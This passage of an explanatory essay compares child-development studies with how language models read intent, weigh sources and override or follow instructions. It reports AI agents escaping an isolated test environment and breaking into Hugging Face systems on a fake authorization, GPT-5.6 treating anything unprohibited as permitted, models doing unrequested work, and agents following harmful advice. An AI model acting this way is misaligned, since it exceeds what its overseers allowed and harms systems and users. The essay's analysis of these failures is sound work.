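Developers' advice to users suggests that models reading too much into examples is still a practical concern. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends that examples "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns", which is in effect what the teacher with 2, 18 and 202 does. The guide gives no figures for how often the problem occurs. It also recommends explaining the reason for an instruction. For instance, a user who forbids ellipses can add that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. If the shop owner added that she refunds anything that arrives broken, the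 model wouldn't have to infer what her three replies have in common.

### Models as teachers

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether models consider the learner when they teach. The study used a game in which a learner travels down a map from stop to stop, collecting points. The learner knows only some of the connections between stops. The teacher sees the whole map and the route the learner took, and can reveal one connection.

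A thoughtful teacher uses the learner's route to infer what the learner doesn't know. If the learner passed up a much better route, they probably didn't know about some connection on it, so the teacher reveals that connection. A lazier teacher just points out a connection between two stops worth a lot of points, which the learner may already know. Some people teach the first way and some the second. Most models' choices fitted the first way best, although a few, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more mixed.

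Harootonian and colleagues then gave the models an exercise that had improved human teaching, in which the teacher first marks three connections that the learner probably doesn't know. The models marked sensible ones, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. Most were already teaching well, so they had less to gain than people did. But for the models that got worse, identifying what the learner didn't know evidently wasn't enough to make them use that information in their teaching.

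### What would settle the question

A model that can teach this way may not recognise when someone is teaching it. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether current models draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how someone chose them. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares how older models respond to a translation that a teacher offers as a correction and to one that the teacher reveals by accident, but it doesn't test what the models infer from what the teacher leaves out.

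The shop owner's three replies could be used to test whether a model reasons as the preschoolers did. In one version, she tells the model she picked them to show how she handles complaints. In another, she says they were the last three in the folder. In a third, she says she was picking out examples but had to stop after three to take a phone call. The model then has to answer a customer whose parcel arrived late but undamaged. If it reasons as the preschoolers did, it should offer a refund more often in the first version than in the other two.

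The experimenter could also ask the model what the owner's policy seems to be. If its answers differ between versions but its replies to the customer don't, the model can make the inference but doesn't act on it. If neither differs, the experimenter could spell out that the owner would have included another kind of reply if she had wanted one, and see whether either changes.

The same kind of inference matters for permissions. A user who tells an agent that it may delete files in two particular folders has implied that it should leave the others alone. An agent that treats the two folders as examples could delete files in a third. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 tended to assume actions were permitted unless explicitly prohibited, which would lead to this mistake. An agent that reads too much into the user's list may have to ask about the third folder, but that does less harm than wrongly deleting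 the files in it. Milli and Dragan's experiment measured only whether the robot guessed correctly, so it doesn't show which assumption is safer when one wrong guess does more harm than the other.

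## The two-informant study and deciding whom to believe

A child who learns from what a teacher leaves out assumes that the teacher knows the subject and wants to help, which isn't true of every adult. *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) tested whether three- and four-year-olds notice when someone gets things wrong, and whether they then learn less from that person.

The children heard two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The same two people then named objects the children had never seen. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review, describes the usual version of this experiment, in which the unreliable speaker might call a ball a chair. Each speaker then gives the same unfamiliar object a different made-up name, such as "dax" or "toma", and the child says which is correct. Nothing about the object favours either name, so the speakers'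 earlier accuracy is the only useful guide.

Koenig and colleagues also checked whether the children could say who had been right or wrong. Those who could do so in both of two tasks later preferred the reliable speaker's names for the new objects, while the others accepted names from either speaker. This doesn't prove that knowing who had been wrong led children to rely on that person less, since an attentive child would probably do better at both.

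### How much a good record counts

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds, covering 88 experiments, in three meta-analyses. Children tended to trust the more knowledgeable of two people, and also the one with the more appealing social characteristics. Both effects were medium to large. Four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept what the knowledgeable person told them.

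The third meta-analysis covered experiments in which one person knew more but the other was more appealing. Children aged four to six consistently preferred the person who knew more, while three-year-olds showed no such preference.

Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, had earlier collected effect sizes for past accuracy in particular. They used d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. These are the medians:

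| Preference for the accurate person | Choosing whom to ask | Choosing whose answer to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Age three | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Age four | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| When social traits interfered | −0.03 | −0.17 |

The bottom row suggests that appealing traits can cancel out a good record, which fits the later finding for three-year-olds but not the one for older children. One experiment in the Brazilian review also conflicts with the finding for older children. Bascandziev and Harris (2016) tested 132 children aged four and five, who preferred the more attractive of two people even when she had made more mistakes. Older preschoolers may favour knowledge on average, but not in every case.

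### Whether children are judging the speaker

Heyes, who also questioned the evidence on eye contact, has a simpler explanation. When someone calls an apple an apple, the word matches what the child sees, but a wrong name doesn't. So the child gradually pays more attention to the accurate speaker and learns more of her words, which can happen without the child forming any opinion of her.

Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order. Forty-two five-year-olds first watched two women on video each give the name "Mido" to a different object. They then heard one woman name ordinary things correctly and the other call a baby a car. Because the children learned who was reliable only after the lesson, their choices could not be explained by greater attention to the reliable woman during it. When tested, 69% chose the object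 that the reliable woman had named, and 74% did so in a second test without the women on the screen. More than half of those who chose it mentioned her reliability when explaining their choice. This is good evidence that five-year-olds can reason about a speaker's record, but Heyes's explanation could still hold for three-year-olds.

Alternatively, children may simply favour whoever seems better overall. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model*, a 2022 review, lists this among several rules of thumb that would produce sensible choices without much thought. But it can't explain the results of a 2013 experiment by Kushnir and others, in which one person knew only the names of toys and another knew only how they worked. Children preferred the first person for names and the second for working a toy.

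*Savvy or haphazard?* reports that among 176 children aged three to six, doing well on one of three kinds of selective trust task was mostly unrelated to doing well on the others, and tests of theory of mind didn't predict performance. Either selective trust is several separate habits rather than a single skill, or the tasks measure each child poorly. The group results are solid, but they are little help in predicting whom a particular child will believe.

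### The stranger in the playground

In the naming experiments, nobody urges a child to believe the wrong person, and a child who does so comes to no harm. In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the University of Toronto psychologist Kang Lee recalls that he found the laboratory results reassuring. But when a television programme later staged some abductions, every child, including the teenagers, left with the stranger.

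Lee and others later ran a controlled version at a Chinese kindergarten, described in *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (2020). A researcher the child knew played with her in the playground, told her to stay there and not to go anywhere with a stranger, and then left. A woman the child had never met then came over, named the child's mother, class and teacher, and invited the child to come and fetch a gift. She gave half of the children the right details and half the wrong ones.

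According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stranger Danger*, 80% of the three- and four-year-olds went with the woman when she had the details right, and 73% went when she had them wrong. Among the five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 77% and 44%. When the stranger was a man, about half of the children refused whether or not he had the details right.

Children in both age groups hesitated longer when the woman got the details wrong. The younger ones had apparently noticed that something was wrong, but most of them went anyway. They failed differently from the children in the naming study who couldn't say who had been wrong.

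The older children's 77% is also worrying, because a woman who knows the mother's name may only have overheard it at the school gate. In a smaller study, Li et al. trained 47 three-year-olds in theory of mind and found that the training made them less likely to go with a stranger. They had also found that three- to five-year-olds with better theory of mind were harder to lure away.

### Three grounds for trust

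The playground study shows why it helps to separate three reasons for believing someone. The first is the person's past accuracy. The second is whether the person has access to the facts this time. An excellent doctor who hasn't seen the X-ray can't say whether the arm is broken. The third is motive, since a car dealer may know what is wrong with a car and have good reason not to mention it.

Children use all three to some extent. Kim and Spelke (2020) found that young children are sensitive to the basis for agreement among several people. For example, ten people who all heard a rumour from the same neighbour are no better evidence than one. On motive, the Brazilian review describes an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber (2009) in which even three-year-olds considered whether a speaker meant well, though the pattern was clearer from the age of four. In another experiment, by Vanderbilt and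 others (2018), three- and four-year-olds trusted a person who didn't know the answer less than one who was clearly trying to deceive, which suggests that preschoolers find ignorance a better reason for doubt than dishonesty.

Researchers have recently tested language models on each of these grounds. Several of the experiments separately test whether a model can identify the weaker source and whether it relies on that source less.

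### Knowing who has the better record

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran something close to the two-informant study on 13 models. In their written scenarios, two sources disagree, for example about where an object is. Earlier checks have confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports but only four of the other's. The experimenters ask the model in one request which source has the better record, and in another to choose which claim to support. They then swap the records, change nothing else, and count how many of the choices switch with them.

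| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't count either choice as correct, because the evidence never settles who is right. But if the records are a fair guide and one of the two claims must be true, the source with the better record is right seven times out of eight. Choosing that source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did, therefore gives the best chance of being right. Qwen3.8-27B had the records and could identify the better one, yet the swap made no difference to its choices.

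GPT-5.4's choices depended on the speakers' access to evidence but hardly at all on their past accuracy. They changed by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or repeated a single one, as with the neighbour's rumour. GPT-6 Sol showed the reverse pattern in that test, where its choices changed by less than one point. But they changed by 42 points in a simpler test that compared two speakers who shared one observation with two who each had their own.

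In some models, a weak response to records was easy to strengthen. Restating the facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26, and adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. The effect on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, never rose above 1 point, whatever the experimenters added. All six models in the table were right at least 97% of the time once a trusted record settled the question, and differences between them appeared only when they had to weigh one source against another.

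### Impossible statistics

A source can also fake access to the facts, most easily by quoting measurements. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on this, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its figure with statistics that were sometimes impossible. The model then gave its own estimate.

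For example, an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports that the company keeps 49% of them, with a range of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of that size would normally give a range about four percentage points wide, not 0.06. When the models reviewed a claim like this alone, all six identified the exact flaw at least 95% of the time. But when the impossible statistics appeared in the chat, they still made the models more inclined to follow the source. Across all the topics, they increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as valid statistics did.

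In one case, the other sources put the figure at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's margin suspicious but then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's figure. On questions about customers, the five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the bad statistic between 12% and 29% of the time. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

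The contrast was at least as sharp for claims about how common a disease is. The same five models identified the impossible figure 75% to 97% of the time when they reviewed such a claim alone, but questioned it in the chat at most about 6% of the time. In marketing claims, no model spotted the impossible figure more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone, so trusting it there was mostly a failure of inference. Jargon from the wrong field influenced the models about as little as a bare claim did.

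Pradhan and Goley then tried warning the models. They conclude that even a checklist naming the exact errors to look for produced only general scepticism, but their figures are more encouraging for some models. They measured trust on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source that disagrees). With the checklist, GPT-5.4's trust in impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its trust in valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5's trust fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Both models became more selective, though Opus also lost some of its trust in valid statistics. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo more trusting of both kinds. In ordinary use, nobody could write such a checklist, because the errors aren't known in advance.

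### Advice from someone with something to gain

To judge how much to discount interested advice, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used a mathematical model of a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about herself:

Value of a recommendation to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

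The number λ runs from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely selfless). Suppose a good product is worth 10 to the listener, a bad one is worth −10, and the speaker earns a commission worth 5 either way. For a friend with a λ of 0.8, recommending the good product is worth 9 and the bad one −7, so she will recommend only the good one. For a salesman with a λ of 0.2, the figures are 6 and 2. He gains from recommending either, so the listener learns much less from his recommendation.

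Wu and colleagues described people who were paid various sums to recommend a product, and asked models how good the product was likely to be. The answers of four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, followed the formula closely, with average correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. When the researchers gave three of those models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube, the correlations fell below 0.2. A sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31.

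A low correlation means that the models' ratings of a product had little to do with their own ratings of the channel's honesty and pay. This could happen even if they distrusted every advert equally, so it doesn't show that they believed the adverts. These models are old too. But they did well on tidy stories and poorly on messy real material, the same pattern as with the comedy dialogue in the tests of indirect speech.

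*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) covers actions as well as opinions. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, as agents on three tasks: finding a safe download among websites carrying real malware, picking the best offer among listings that included a real scam, and choosing the one code change that fixed a security hole. Another model sent them suggestions, sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful.

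Without advice, the agents succeeded about 70% of the time. Harmful advice lowered this by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Yet when asked to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, the agents gave harmful suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They could evaluate the advice when asked, but often followed the harmful advice anyway. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but every model did much worse with a harmful adviser.

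Robinson and colleagues built a system that makes the agent consult its own judgment. One query extracts the action the adviser wants, a second rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action as though there were no adviser. A formula then updates an estimate of the adviser's helpfulness. If the advised action differs from the one the agent chose on its own, the agent follows the adviser only when this estimate is higher than the agent's usual success rate.

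The system recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to harmful advice, but it also removed 17 of the 20 points gained from helpful advice. Both effects follow from the formula, in which one suggestion with a positive rating *v* raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25*v*². An agent that normally succeeds 70% of the time will therefore follow a first suggestion it disagrees with only if it rates that suggestion above 0.89. The typical good suggestion is rated only 0.54. The system protects the agent mostly by having it ignore the adviser, which is sensible with a stranger but wastes a competent colleague's advice.

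### A user who insists

Users also tell a model that it is wrong, and sometimes they are right. A model that never gives in can't learn of its mistakes, so counting how often it gives in says little about its judgment. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had got wrong. The pressure took the same forms in both cases, such as repetition, a claim of expertise or a cited textbook. They measured discrimination with a formula from signal detection theory:

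d′ = z(share of times it gives in when the user is right) − z(share of times it gives in when the user is wrong)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0. A model that gives in to 95% of correct users and 80% of mistaken ones has a d′ of 0.80. A model that gives in to 70% of correct users and 20% of mistaken ones has a d′ of 1.37. The second model gives in to fewer correct users but is better at telling them from mistaken ones.

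GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a mistaken user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which is too often for the formula to be meaningful.

More forceful wording made little difference, though it made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give in. Citations had a larger effect than wording. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which should have made this easier to tell. A reference that a model couldn't look up seems to have had much the same effect as the analyst's impossible margin.

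Telling a model to change its answer only for good evidence mostly made it less likely to change its answer at all. With that instruction, Llama's rate of accepting mistaken claims of authority fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting correct ones also fell, from 99% to 38%.

In the second half of the study, by contrast, most of the models resisted pressure. The same models acted as customer-service agents that could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed a check. Users without a valid check tried most of the kinds of pressure used in the first half. Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and they still served at least 98% of the users who had passed. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first half. The two smallest models broke the rule. Ministral 3B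 did so 58 times, and in 45 of those the user had claimed some kind of authority.

In this case the models had a clear rule and one reliable line of text showing whether it applied, so they didn't have to judge whether the user was trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar improvement when a trusted record settled the disagreement between their two sources.

### When an instruction rests on a false claim

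Many instructions include a factual claim. A user who writes "the backup finished last night, so wipe the old drive" may be entitled to have the drive wiped and still be wrong about the backup. Perhaps she heard about it from a colleague who is wrong half the time.

Robinson and colleagues describe a real case of a false claim of permission. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left each other messages on an improvised board. One agent reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another then posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and ran the code. It had stated the rule itself but accepted a poor source's word that the rule no longer applied.

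None of the experiments above tests a user's instruction with a false premise, but they suggest what to expect. An agent may well notice that the backup log stops halfway and still wipe the drive, perhaps mentioning the log in its report. It would then have failed to act on an inference, much like the younger children who hesitated and then sided with the stranger. Precise detail should make this mistake more likely, because "Backup complete at 03:14, 48,212 files, no errors" looks like the result of a check even if someone typed it from memory. An agent that combines the user's message with several other documents may also miss a problem that it would have caught in any one of them.

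Warning the agent to be suspicious would probably make it refuse some jobs it should do, as the warnings in these studies often did. A better precaution is to give it something to check and a rule for acting on the result. Here it could open the backup, compare the files with those on the drive, and wipe the drive only if they match. Then it wouldn't matter much whether the colleague was reliable.

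## The broken-cup study and serving the purpose instead of the words

If a user asks an agent to wipe a drive because she wrongly thinks it is backed up, doing what she asks would defeat her own purpose. Martin and Olson (2013), in *When kids know better*, put three-year-olds in a similar situation with lower stakes. In one example, an adult who wanted to pour water asked for a cup with a hole in it.

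The children first got to know four pairs of objects. Besides the two cups, there were a working marker and a dried-out one, a real hammer and a soft toy one, and a working phone and a plastic one. (The researchers had also tried a real and a fake apple, but Yale Daily News reports that children often mistook the fake one for real, and one child bit into it.) The experimenter said what she wanted to do, such as write a note or make a call, then pointed at one object in a pair and asked for it. Both objects were within the child's reach, but only the child could see that one was broken.

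The BPS Research Digest (2013), a psychology blog, reports the results of the first study, which involved 19 children. When the experimenter asked for the working object, the children gave it to her 97.4% of the time. When she asked for the broken one, they gave it to her only 31.6% of the time and otherwise tended to give her the working one. If each child had two requests of each kind, those figures represent 37 and 12 of 38 trials. The children often explained the swap without prompting.

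A second and third study suggest that three-year-olds didn't simply prefer to hand over things that work. In the second, the experimenter wanted the objects only to throw them away, and the children generally gave her whatever she asked for, broken or not. In the third, she sometimes wanted an object for an unusual use. Children who withheld a leaky cup from someone pouring water would hand one over for cutting a circle in play dough, where the hole made no difference. They also warned an adult who was about to make a mistake by herself. ScienceBlog's *3-year-olds will override adults' instructions if they 'know better'* gives the examples of reaching for an empty crayon box to draw a picture and putting on a wet sweatshirt to get warm.

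### When younger and older children override a request

*What you really want* (Anderson and Martin, 2023) reports a similar study with two-year-olds. The children learned that a colourful tube played music when someone dropped a block into it. Some blocks were in an open, transparent container and others in a closed, opaque one. A second adult came in, said "I see a block" and asked for "the block" so that she could play a song. She could only have meant one in the transparent container. When both kinds of block worked, 19 of 20 children gave her a visible one, but when only the hidden blocks worked, 15 of 20 gave her a hidden one.

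Anderson and Martin chose not to have the experimenter point, because children this young find it hard to resist a pointing gesture. This made their request easier to override than Martin and Olson's, and a hidden block was still a block.

The children may also have wanted to hear the tune themselves. To check, the researchers taught 20 others that only the hidden blocks played music, then had the adult ask for a block to finish a tower. Eleven children gave her a visible block and nine a hidden one, and 18 of the 20 handed the block to her instead of putting it in the tube. Anderson and Martin conclude that the toddlers in the first experiment were considering her goal. They are probably right, but this check is weak support. A drop from 15 hidden blocks to nine would happen by chance about one time in ten. And since either kind would do for a tower, nearly all the children should have given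 her a visible block.

None of these adults wanted a broken cup or a silent block for its own sake. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016), in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, asked whether five-year-olds would also override what somebody really wants. If a friend wants to light a candle and asks for a lighter you know is empty, you can hand him another, and he will presumably thank you. But if a child asks for a lighter that works and you offer a toy, you are overriding the child's wishes for the child's own good.

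In the experiment, children watched a boy called Benjamin on a screen (girls watched a girl called Simone) and believed they could send him a snack. He asked for chocolate. His mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him really sick, and he agreed that it did. Only 5 of 20 children sent him the chocolate, and the others sent fruit snacks. When the mother said only that he had been sick the week before, 15 of 20 sent the chocolate.

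The children were less protective when the alternative was carrots, and 15 of 20 sent the chocolate despite the mother's warning. They were willing to send carrots, though, since 15 of 20 did so when the child on the screen asked for them.

When the experimenter asked the 15 children who sent fruit snacks why they had chosen them, only 4 mentioned that chocolate might make Benjamin sick. The children acted on the mother's warning but mostly didn't give it as their reason, so what someone says about a choice can be an incomplete guide to what they do. This was also true of the models in several earlier experiments, which reached the right conclusion when asked and then didn't act on it.

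Children also have expectations about how others will respond to such requests. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, told 502 children aged 3 to 12 a story in which Alex unknowingly asks Taylor for a broken cup. When Alex wanted to drink water, 68% of the children expected Taylor to give the unbroken one. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball rolling away, 42% did. When children heard that the two were classmates, 60% expected Taylor to give the unbroken cup, compared with 38% when they heard that the two were enemies. Children apparently expect people who dislike each other to do exactly what they are asked, which is close to the deliberate misreading that other studies have examined.

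### When children override too much

Martin and Olson's first study could hardly have detected a child being too eager to improve on a request, because when the adult asked for the good cup, the only alternative was a broken one. Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, came closer to measuring this overeagerness, with 40 children aged about three and three-quarters.

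An adult could get a marble out of a box with a long stick but not with a short one. She reached for one of the two and asked the child to push it over to her. Sometimes she had the marble box on her lap, and sometimes only a bucket to put a stick in, so that either stick would do. For half the children, covers hid most of each stick from the adult, and she couldn't tell which was which. These were the results when she reached for the short stick:

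| What the adult could see | Had the marble box, but the child gave her the short stick | Had only the bucket, but the child gave her the long stick |
|---|---|---|
| Both sticks in full | 22% | 38% |
| Only the ends | 67% | 35% |

The middle column shows literal compliance. The right-hand column shows a harmless kind of overreach, since the child ignored the adult's choice when nothing required it. The children had used the long stick to win marbles themselves, so some of them may just have liked it better.

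Oddly, children corrected the adult less when she couldn't see her mistake. Hepach and colleagues suggest that with the covers on, children may have suspected that they were missing something and become reluctant to correct her. But Martin and Olson's adult couldn't see the fault either, and most children corrected her. Hepach and colleagues also describe the child's own view as complete in the procedure but partly blocked in a caption, so the covers may have confused the children. Knowing why children corrected her less would be useful, because an AI agent has usually opened files that the user hasn't looked at, so it may see mistakes that the user can't.

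The same team tested eight chimpanzees with a box of juice and two straws. When another chimpanzee needed the long straw but reached for the short one, the chimpanzees being tested pushed the long one over 49% of the time, and 53% of the time when there was no juice. This doesn't really support the claim in the paper's title that chimpanzees help others with what they want. If they did, they would have pushed the short straw over nearly every time.

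Children can also ignore an adult's deliberate choice. DiYanni and Kelemen (2008) had an adult pick up a good tool by accident, put it back on purpose and choose one that couldn't do the job. Children of all ages used the good tool when she asked them to do the task for her. Their choice was right only if she had made a mistake, and she might have had a reason they didn't know about. When she made claims about what her tool was designed for, three-year-olds copied her more, but four-year-olds still didn't.

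A programmer might tell an agent to use an old version of some software because a customer's computers can't run the new one. An agent that switches to the new version, which is better in every way it can see, makes the same choice as the four-year-olds.

In *Happily Unhelpful*, a survey of parents with children aged one to four, most parents said their children helped in unhelpful ways. They reported no increase in this unhelpful help with age.

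### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A listener has to decide how sure to be before departing from what the speaker said. Suppose departing from the words gains G if the speaker would have wanted it and loses L if she wouldn't, compared with doing as she asked. If p is the probability that she would have wanted it, departing is worthwhile on average when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (G + L)

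With cups, a wrong swap does about as much harm as a right one does good, so the listener only needs to be more than 50% sure that the swap is right. If a wrong guess would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the listener should be 99% sure.

A developer can make a model less literal by letting it depart from the words of an instruction with less confidence. Its judgment about what people want stays the same, so it will also make more unwelcome changes. Requiring more confidence has the opposite effect. The model needs better judgment or better information to reduce both errors at once. In the stick experiment, the children who shared a full view with the adult made far fewer literal mistakes than those who didn't (22% against 67%), but made needless swaps at about the same rate.

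Some mistakes can come from either taking an instruction too literally or guessing wrongly at its purpose. In OpenAI's example, an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes every file. It may have taken "clean up" to mean "empty", or it may equally have guessed that the user wanted a fresh start. Telling it to be more literal would prevent only the second mistake.

### Literal compliance in deployed models

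Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns developers that the model takes instructions literally, especially at lower effort settings, which reduce how much work it puts into an answer. According to Anthropic, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another and "does not infer requests you didn't make". Someone who wants the same formatting throughout a document should therefore write "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

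Anthropic presents this as useful because it makes the model more precise and predictable. A company that uses a model to copy order numbers out of thousands of emails doesn't want it to add summaries because a few customers sounded confused. The program that receives the numbers would probably fail.

The same trait can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers sometimes ask a model to review code and "only report high-severity issues". Anthropic says Opus 4.8 finds more bugs than earlier models but may follow this instruction more faithfully, and so leave out bugs it found but judged minor. A team that counts reported bugs could then conclude the new model is worse. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list.

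Anthropic also says in its general guide that a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if she wanted the model to make the changes. This is a doubtful example of an error, since most people who ask a colleague to suggest changes to a report would be annoyed to find it rewritten. Anthropic offers developers two opposite standing instructions, one telling the model to make changes by default and the other telling it to hold back until the user clearly asks. The user's words are the same in either case, so the better instruction depends on the product.

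### Overreach in deployed models

Claude Fable 5 sometimes does things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions drafting an email and making backup branches, which are parallel copies of a project's code. Neither does much harm unless the email is sent. Anthropic advises developers to state what the model should and shouldn't do. In particular, when a user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud, the model should report what it finds and not fix anything until the user asks.

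The backups show how hard it is to define overreach. OpenAI's *Model Spec* recommends that an assistant back things up before an irreversible step. A copy made just before a risky deletion is therefore a sensible precaution, but copies made before every small edit are clutter that someone will have to delete.

Deleting files is more serious. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 treated anything not prohibited as permitted, and a model that does this can do a lot of damage with only a plausible purpose.

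A single model can make both errors. Claude Fable 5.1 may fix nearby code or add more tests than a change needs, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, yet it also stops to ask permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic has a separate remedy for each:

- To limit the extras, a developer can tell the model to report other problems it notices instead of fixing them. Anthropic says this substantially reduces unrequested additions, with no measurable change in how often the model succeeds at its task.
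- To stop the needless questions, a developer can tell the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer. Anthropic warns that this can also make it less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous.

The second remedy clearly reduces one error at the risk of increasing another. The first suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce overreach with little downside, but Anthropic publishes no figures for either remedy. Success at the task also may not be a sensitive measure, because a model that had become too literal could still pass every test while leaving out something the user would have liked.

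The topics Anthropic lists for each model's guide suggest that it has had to correct both tendencies. They include literal instruction following for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, scope for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and both approvals and "caution that builds up" for Fable 5.2. The topics don't show how often each problem occurs.

Long jobs make overreach more likely because they leave more for the model to decide. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the model making its best guess about what the user wants when the instructions don't cover something. If a job has 20 such gaps and the model guesses right 95% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

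### Giving the reason as well as the request

The adult in the broken-cup study gave a reason when she asked for the cup. When she said she wanted to pour some water, the child could tell that the cup wouldn't work, but when she wanted to cut play dough, the child could tell that the same cup was fine. So a reason can justify departing from a request or following one that looks like a mistake.

Anthropic similarly says that Fable 5 tends to do better when it understands the intent behind a request, and suggests that users say what the larger task is, who it is for and what they need the result for. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send a client the March price list, which an April list has since replaced. If she adds "so that they can order today", the agent has good grounds to think she wants the April list, but if she adds "so that they can see what has gone up", she wants the March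 one.

But an agent that knows the reason for a request can also act on it in ways the user doesn't want. An agent that knows the client needs to order today might send a reminder to the client's boss. So a user who gives her reason may also need to say where the job stops, for example by adding "just send the list".

OpenAI tells its models to consider the purpose behind an instruction but not to pursue that purpose in ways the instruction neither states nor logically requires. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree in advance on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and check. The assistant may not go beyond that agreement, even if doing so seems best for the user.

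Under such rules, most of what the three-year-olds did would probably be acceptable if they mentioned the swap. An agent asked to send a file that turns out to be corrupted could send a working copy and say so. What the five-year-olds did with the chocolate would not be acceptable, because Benjamin knew what chocolate did to him and wanted it anyway. OpenAI says that an assistant may push back politely in such cases but should respect the user's final decision.

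### What an agent risks that a child does not

When a three-year-old guesses wrong about which cup an adult wants, the adult loses a few seconds. She sees the mistake at once, and the cup she asked for is still on the table. An AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and some mistakes, such as sending an email or deleting a folder with no backup, can't be undone.

An agent also makes the same kind of decision far more often. If a model misjudges what people want in one request in a thousand, it will make about a thousand mistakes in a million requests. Those mistakes may also share a cause, such as a tendency to treat old files as rubbish, which would affect the same sort of user repeatedly.

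These differences are a reason to require more certainty before an agent departs from its instructions, but they don't make literal compliance safe. If a user asks an agent to wipe a drive that holds the only copy of someone's photographs, following the instruction literally destroys them. It is often better to take an action that can be undone and that serves the user whether or not they meant the instruction literally. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to delete six months of old promotional emails and unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read. The assistant offers to archive the emails instead and to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing her.

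This resembles the child's swap, because the user asked for deletion and the assistant proposes something else. But the assistant proposes the change before making it, so she can say if she does want the emails gone. However, OpenAI warns that people who are asked for too many confirmations can start approving everything automatically, so an agent shouldn't ask about every newsletter.

### Whether literalness is a missing ability or a trained choice

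A model that formats only the first section of a document may have failed to infer that the user wanted the rest done too. Or it may have inferred this and still done only what she asked, because its training favoured that. An instruction may be enough to change a trained choice, but a model that missed the inference needs better judgment.

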